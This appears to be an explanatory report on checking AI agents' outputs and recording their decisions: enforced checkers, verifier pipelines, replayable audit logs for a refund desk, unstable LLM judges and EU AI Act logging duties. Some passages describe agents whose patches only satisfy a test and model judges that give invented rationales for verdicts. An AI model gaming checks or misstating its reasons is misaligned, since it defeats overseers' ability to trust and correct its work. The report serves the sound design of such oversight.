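- **Enforced verdicts.** The program that runs the agent acts on the verdict, so the agent cannot ignore it.
- **One level of specification per checker.** Each checker tests either a single step, the way the steps fit together, or the final result, so a refusal shows where the fault arose.
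- **A finite number of refusals.** When an output has used up its allowance, the run ends in an abstention that names the level that failed.

The third condition is easiest to see in code. Suppose someone reports that timestamps lose their time zone, and the fix has to change two files that must agree on a format. The lowest checker confirms that each edit applies and passes its own tests. The middle one runs the rest of the test suite to check whether the edits work together. The top one runs the test from the bug report, and a judge considers whether the patch fixes the problem or only satisfies that test. If both edits pass their own tests but the suite fails, the agent has to reconsider how the files fit together, and rewriting one edit again would waste time.

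The limit on refusals prevents endless loops and restricts how many chances the agent has to get a wrong output past the checker. Some objections are also impossible to satisfy. In *VReAct*'s tests, a judge rejected all five plans it saw, usually because the plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so writing another plan could not help, and without a limit the agent would never have started work.

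### A pilot with 47 runs

*VReAct* tried part of this design on questions that require four linked facts, with a small model (8 billion parameters) in every role. The pilot compared five set-ups:

| Set-up | Runs | Correct answers | Runs without an answer | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Program checks, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
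| Program checks and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Program checks, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

There were only five questions, and most set-ups tried each one twice. With program checks and no planner, the second pass repeated the first exactly, so the eight correct answers cover only four questions.

The program checks may not explain the improvement. The three set-ups with checks also had code that stopped the agent from repeating an action. The plain agents failed mostly by calling one tool over and over, which that code alone might have prevented. The pilot shows that an agent can stop for a stated reason when it can't find an answer. It provides no evidence on false acceptance, because no set-up delivered a wrong answer.

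In nine cases, a refusal led the agent to produce a different answer that then passed. Program checks refused 24 times and led to eight of these corrections, while the judge refused three times and led to one, so a third of refusals led to a correction in both cases. The programs ran first, so the judge saw only what they had let through. The programs' advantage was that they caught most of the faults without a model call.

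The judge corrected only one fault, a placeholder that the agent had submitted as its answer. All seven program checks on answers had missed it, but three lines of code were enough to catch it afterwards. *VReAct* therefore recommends running a judge during development and writing a program check for each fault the judge repeatedly finds.

### When a program computes the verdict from models' work

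A pipeline can use models to decide what to check without letting them decide whether the output passes. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* divides the work as follows:

1. One model breaks the agent's work into claims. Another lists what the task requires, without seeing the agent's work or its account of it.
2. A critic looks for a result that would meet every listed requirement and still fail the task, or one that would fail a requirement and still be right.
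3. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the check was suitable and ran properly.
4. A fixed program combines the results into a verdict.

The program reports an output as verified only if every check passed and the evidence was conclusive. Some of that evidence must come from the delivered files, not just the record of the run. The program also needs conclusive evidence to report an output as refuted.

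In one test, each method chose one of five recorded runs for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The choice mattered on only 36 tasks, where some runs had passed and others had failed. On those 36, an ordinary judge using GPT-5.6 Luna chose a passing run 24 times, and the new system, using the same model, did so 30 times. Over all 89 tasks, the judge chose a passing run 74 times and the new system 80 times.

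The system's lead over the best judge is smaller. A judge using DeepSeek V4 Flash has a published result equivalent to about 28 of the 36 tasks. The scoring may also favour the new system, because a task counted as a success if any of the runs tied for first had passed, and a system with a few fixed verdicts is more likely to produce ties.

The system also checked an agent's work while the agent was still running. On the first two benchmarks in the table, when an agent tried to stop without a passing verdict, the system sent it back to work, up to three times.

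| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The verifier is slow. An agent took about three minutes to produce a Terminal-Bench run, and the verifier took tens of minutes to check it. The ordinary judge needed about five comparisons per task, at a few seconds each. With the verifier attached, agents took about ten times as long overall. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* did not test how well an agent would do if it spent that time on fresh attempts, and it ran each task only once per setup.

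The extra checking time produces evidence that someone else can rerun. One agent wrote a fast function for a standard matrix calculation, and the benchmark gave it full marks after testing its correctness on one random matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which rounding turned a small difference into zero, so the function returned a wrong result. The verifier stored that matrix with the verdict, so a reviewer can run the function on it without trusting any model's opinion.

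The models still choose what to check, and they can choose badly. On one task, the agent had to find the fifth most similar document in a collection and got the ranking wrong. The verifier accepted that ranking as evidence and passed the answer. In two of the six tasks where the verifier chose a failing run, it had rejected the only passing run because it read one clause of the task too literally.

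### What a reviewer needs to replay a decision

Months after a refund, a customer may complain, or an auditor may ask whether every refund in October followed the policy. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists what someone has to specify before anyone can audit the claim that they all did: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a conclusion. If a required record is missing and the others don't show a violation, the right conclusion is "undecidable".

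To replay a single decision, a reviewer needs:

- the input, meaning the exact call that the agent wanted to make;
- the rule and its version, since the shop may have changed the deadline since then;
- the data that the checker consulted, with the values it read and the time it read them;
- the verdict;
- the failing case, meaning the values that broke the rule.

The record should also include an identifier that links it to the action. The log should store the data used in the check as well as its source. If the log contains only "deliveries table" and someone later corrects a delivery date, replaying the decision could give a different verdict even though the program worked correctly.

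The record should list every rule that failed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations that 20 language models wrote for refusals by rule-based systems. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much money and owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified them. The model mentioned only the money, so the family could bring their assets below the limit, reapply and be refused again. In six of the seven rule systems, when a request failed for several independent reasons, fixing just one still led to a refusal at least 95% of the time.

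A pipeline that stops at the first refusal saves money but leaves the record incomplete. The refund desk can run all its cheap rules on every request. If any rule refuses the request, the desk can skip the expensive checks and record them as "not run", because a reader might assume that checks missing from the record had passed.

The harness should save the record before it acts on the verdict. Many logs use a *hash chain* to protect against tampering. Each record contains a code computed from its own contents and the previous record's code, so changing an old record breaks the chain. But if a crash deletes the newest records, the rest of the chain is still valid. Shaw tested this with a database that confirmed each record before it was safely on disk. Over five runs with crashes, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain passed verification.

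The normal set-up returned each decision only after saving its record to disk. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full disks, every decision that reached a client had a record. Providing this guarantee took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer organisation could still get about 58 decisions a second on one laptop, which is plenty for most refund desks.

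Even a complete log of decisions doesn't record which actions were carried out. In Shaw's runs, 4,548 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting, and 287 never arrived. The reviewer still has to check the payments table to find out whether a permitted refund was paid.

### One refused refund, recorded twice

In an invented case, a customer received €80 headphones on 1 October 2026 and asked for a refund on 11 November, choosing "changed my mind" on the return form. The shop's limit is 30 days. The table shows what the log might contain if a program made the decision and if a judge did.

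| Field | Record from a program | Record from a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Request | R-58213: refund 8,000 cents on order A-10427 | The same |
| Rule and version | Refund rules 3.2: without a fault, at most 30 days after delivery | Refund policy of 1 September 2026, judge prompt 12 |
| Checker | Code version 9f41c7 | Model name, dated version and settings |
| Data read, 11 November, 10:42 | Delivered 1 October; reason "changed my mind"; €80 paid by card; no earlier refund | The same data, and the full conversation |
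| Results by rule | Owner: pass. Amount: pass. Payment method: pass. Deadline: fail | None |
| Failing case | 41 days, limit 30 | None |
| Verdict | Refuse | Refuse |
| Stated reason | Deadline exceeded by 11 days | "The request came well after the return window, and the customer reports no fault." |

Both verdicts are right, and both reasons would make sense to the customer. A reviewer can confirm either verdict by counting the days, and can also check the program's decision by running version 9f41c7 on the stored data. Counting the days doesn't show how the judge reached its refusal, or whether it would refuse the next request like this one.

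With a better prompt, the judge model could fill the two empty fields by reporting a result for each rule and the values it used. The model would still have written those entries itself, so a program should compare them with the stored data.

### What a judge's record cannot guarantee

A judge may give a different verdict when it sees the same case again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict for that task. At temperature zero, the figure was 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. The answers were close in quality, which makes this a hard test. Their order also varied between repeats, so a preference for the first answer could explain part of the variation.

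*Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one. The Veritas audit also found verdicts that changed on identical input.

These differences can cancel out in an average. When *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated a judge's scoring ten times on 200 cases per task, the average scores hardly moved. But a stable average is little help to a customer whose request might have been decided differently on another run.

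When Yagubyan reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A log that gives only the model's name therefore omits the prompt's wording, which can affect the verdict.

Repeating the call makes a verdict more stable. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 calls matched the majority of 50 calls 95% of the time on average. But repetition doesn't make the verdict more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded student essays several times each. The repeated grades agreed with one another but still showed each model's tendency to grade too harshly or too generously.

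Replaying a verdict also becomes harder when the model changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on essays from a Brazilian exam, and the average score shifted every time, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. The largest shift came from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Partway through the study, the hosting service cut off access to another judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and all 12 test requests to it then failed. A reviewer can't replay a verdict from a model that is no longer available, and running a newer model shows only what the newer model would decide.

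A company can reduce this problem by using a fixed model version and keeping a set of old cases to rerun whenever the version changes. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest took about 100.

When a replay gives a different result, the cause can be random variation, a new model version or a changed input. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, argues that the record must therefore include the model's version and configuration. It also labels each field in a sample record by the source of its evidence, and only the stated rationale relies on the agent's own account.

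That rationale may not describe what caused the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels attached to summaries and found that judges often produced explanations justifying the altered label. The study covered only summaries and gave no confidence intervals, so it doesn't show how often to expect this elsewhere. At the refund desk, a judge might refuse a request because the customer was rude and then cite the deadline as the reason.

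A reviewer can test a model judge's rationale by changing the fact it cites. If the judge cites the deadline, the reviewer can move the delivery date to 1 November and run the judge again. If the verdict is still a refusal, the deadline wasn't the whole reason. The reviewer should run both versions several times, since a single changed verdict could be chance. A program doesn't need this test if its log takes the reason from the same comparison that produced the verdict.

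### What a program's log leaves out

The program's record shows the 30-day limit, but not why the shop chose it, who approved it, or whether anyone considered customers who were in hospital when the parcel arrived. If the limit in the policy is "30 working days" and a developer wrote "30 days", the log will record each wrong refusal as a correct application of version 3.2.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends linking technical events to the people responsible for them and to approvals, exceptions and limits on use. Each version of the refund rules could list the policy clause it implements, the person who approved the translation and the test cases it passed. When an employee overrides a refusal, the log should record that as a separate decision, with the employee's name and reason.

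Logs can also miss problems in how people work with the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carries out. If an employee approves every doubtful refund without reading it, the log shows a human approval each time. The time between opening and approving each case would better indicate whether the employee had read it.

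### Evidence files

In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, Niko Matsakis (2026) describes a way to use a model's judgement and still check part of its record with a program. This method suits requirements that are hard to formalise, such as a rule that a warning must be "prominent" on every relevant form. An agent decides whether the software meets the requirement, then writes an *evidence file* with its reasoning and the inputs it used, such as particular functions and tests.

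A program then checks every change to the software. It confirms that each requirement has an evidence file and that the inputs in the file match the current code. It can't check the reasoning, but if someone edits a function listed in the file, the check fails until an agent has looked at the requirement again. Matsakis's tool for this, Habeas Codicem, also requires the agent to include in the file any function or test that developers have linked to the requirement.

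Other agents can review the stored reasoning later, even if the code hasn't changed. Matsakis expects them to find mistakes that the first agent missed, particularly as models improve. He calls this a "correctness ratchet", although a later agent could also replace a good judgement with a bad one. He reports no error rates, and his evidence is his own experience on a few projects.

The refund desk could apply the same idea to its exception for faulty items. If the judge's record includes the wording of the policy clause and the judge's reasoning, then after the shop rewrites the clause, a program can list every open case that needs a new verdict.

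### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Some companies will have to keep logs by law. Article 12 of the EU AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market, and help the organisation using the system monitor it.

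The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the level of traceability must suit the system's purpose. The article doesn't require that a reviewer be able to replay a decision, and it doesn't favour programs over model judges. Under Article 26(6), organisations that use a high-risk system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

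These duties were due to begin for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, they begin on 2 August 2028, as the annotated text of *Article 12* shows. An ordinary refund desk would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that assesses whether people can repay a loan probably would.
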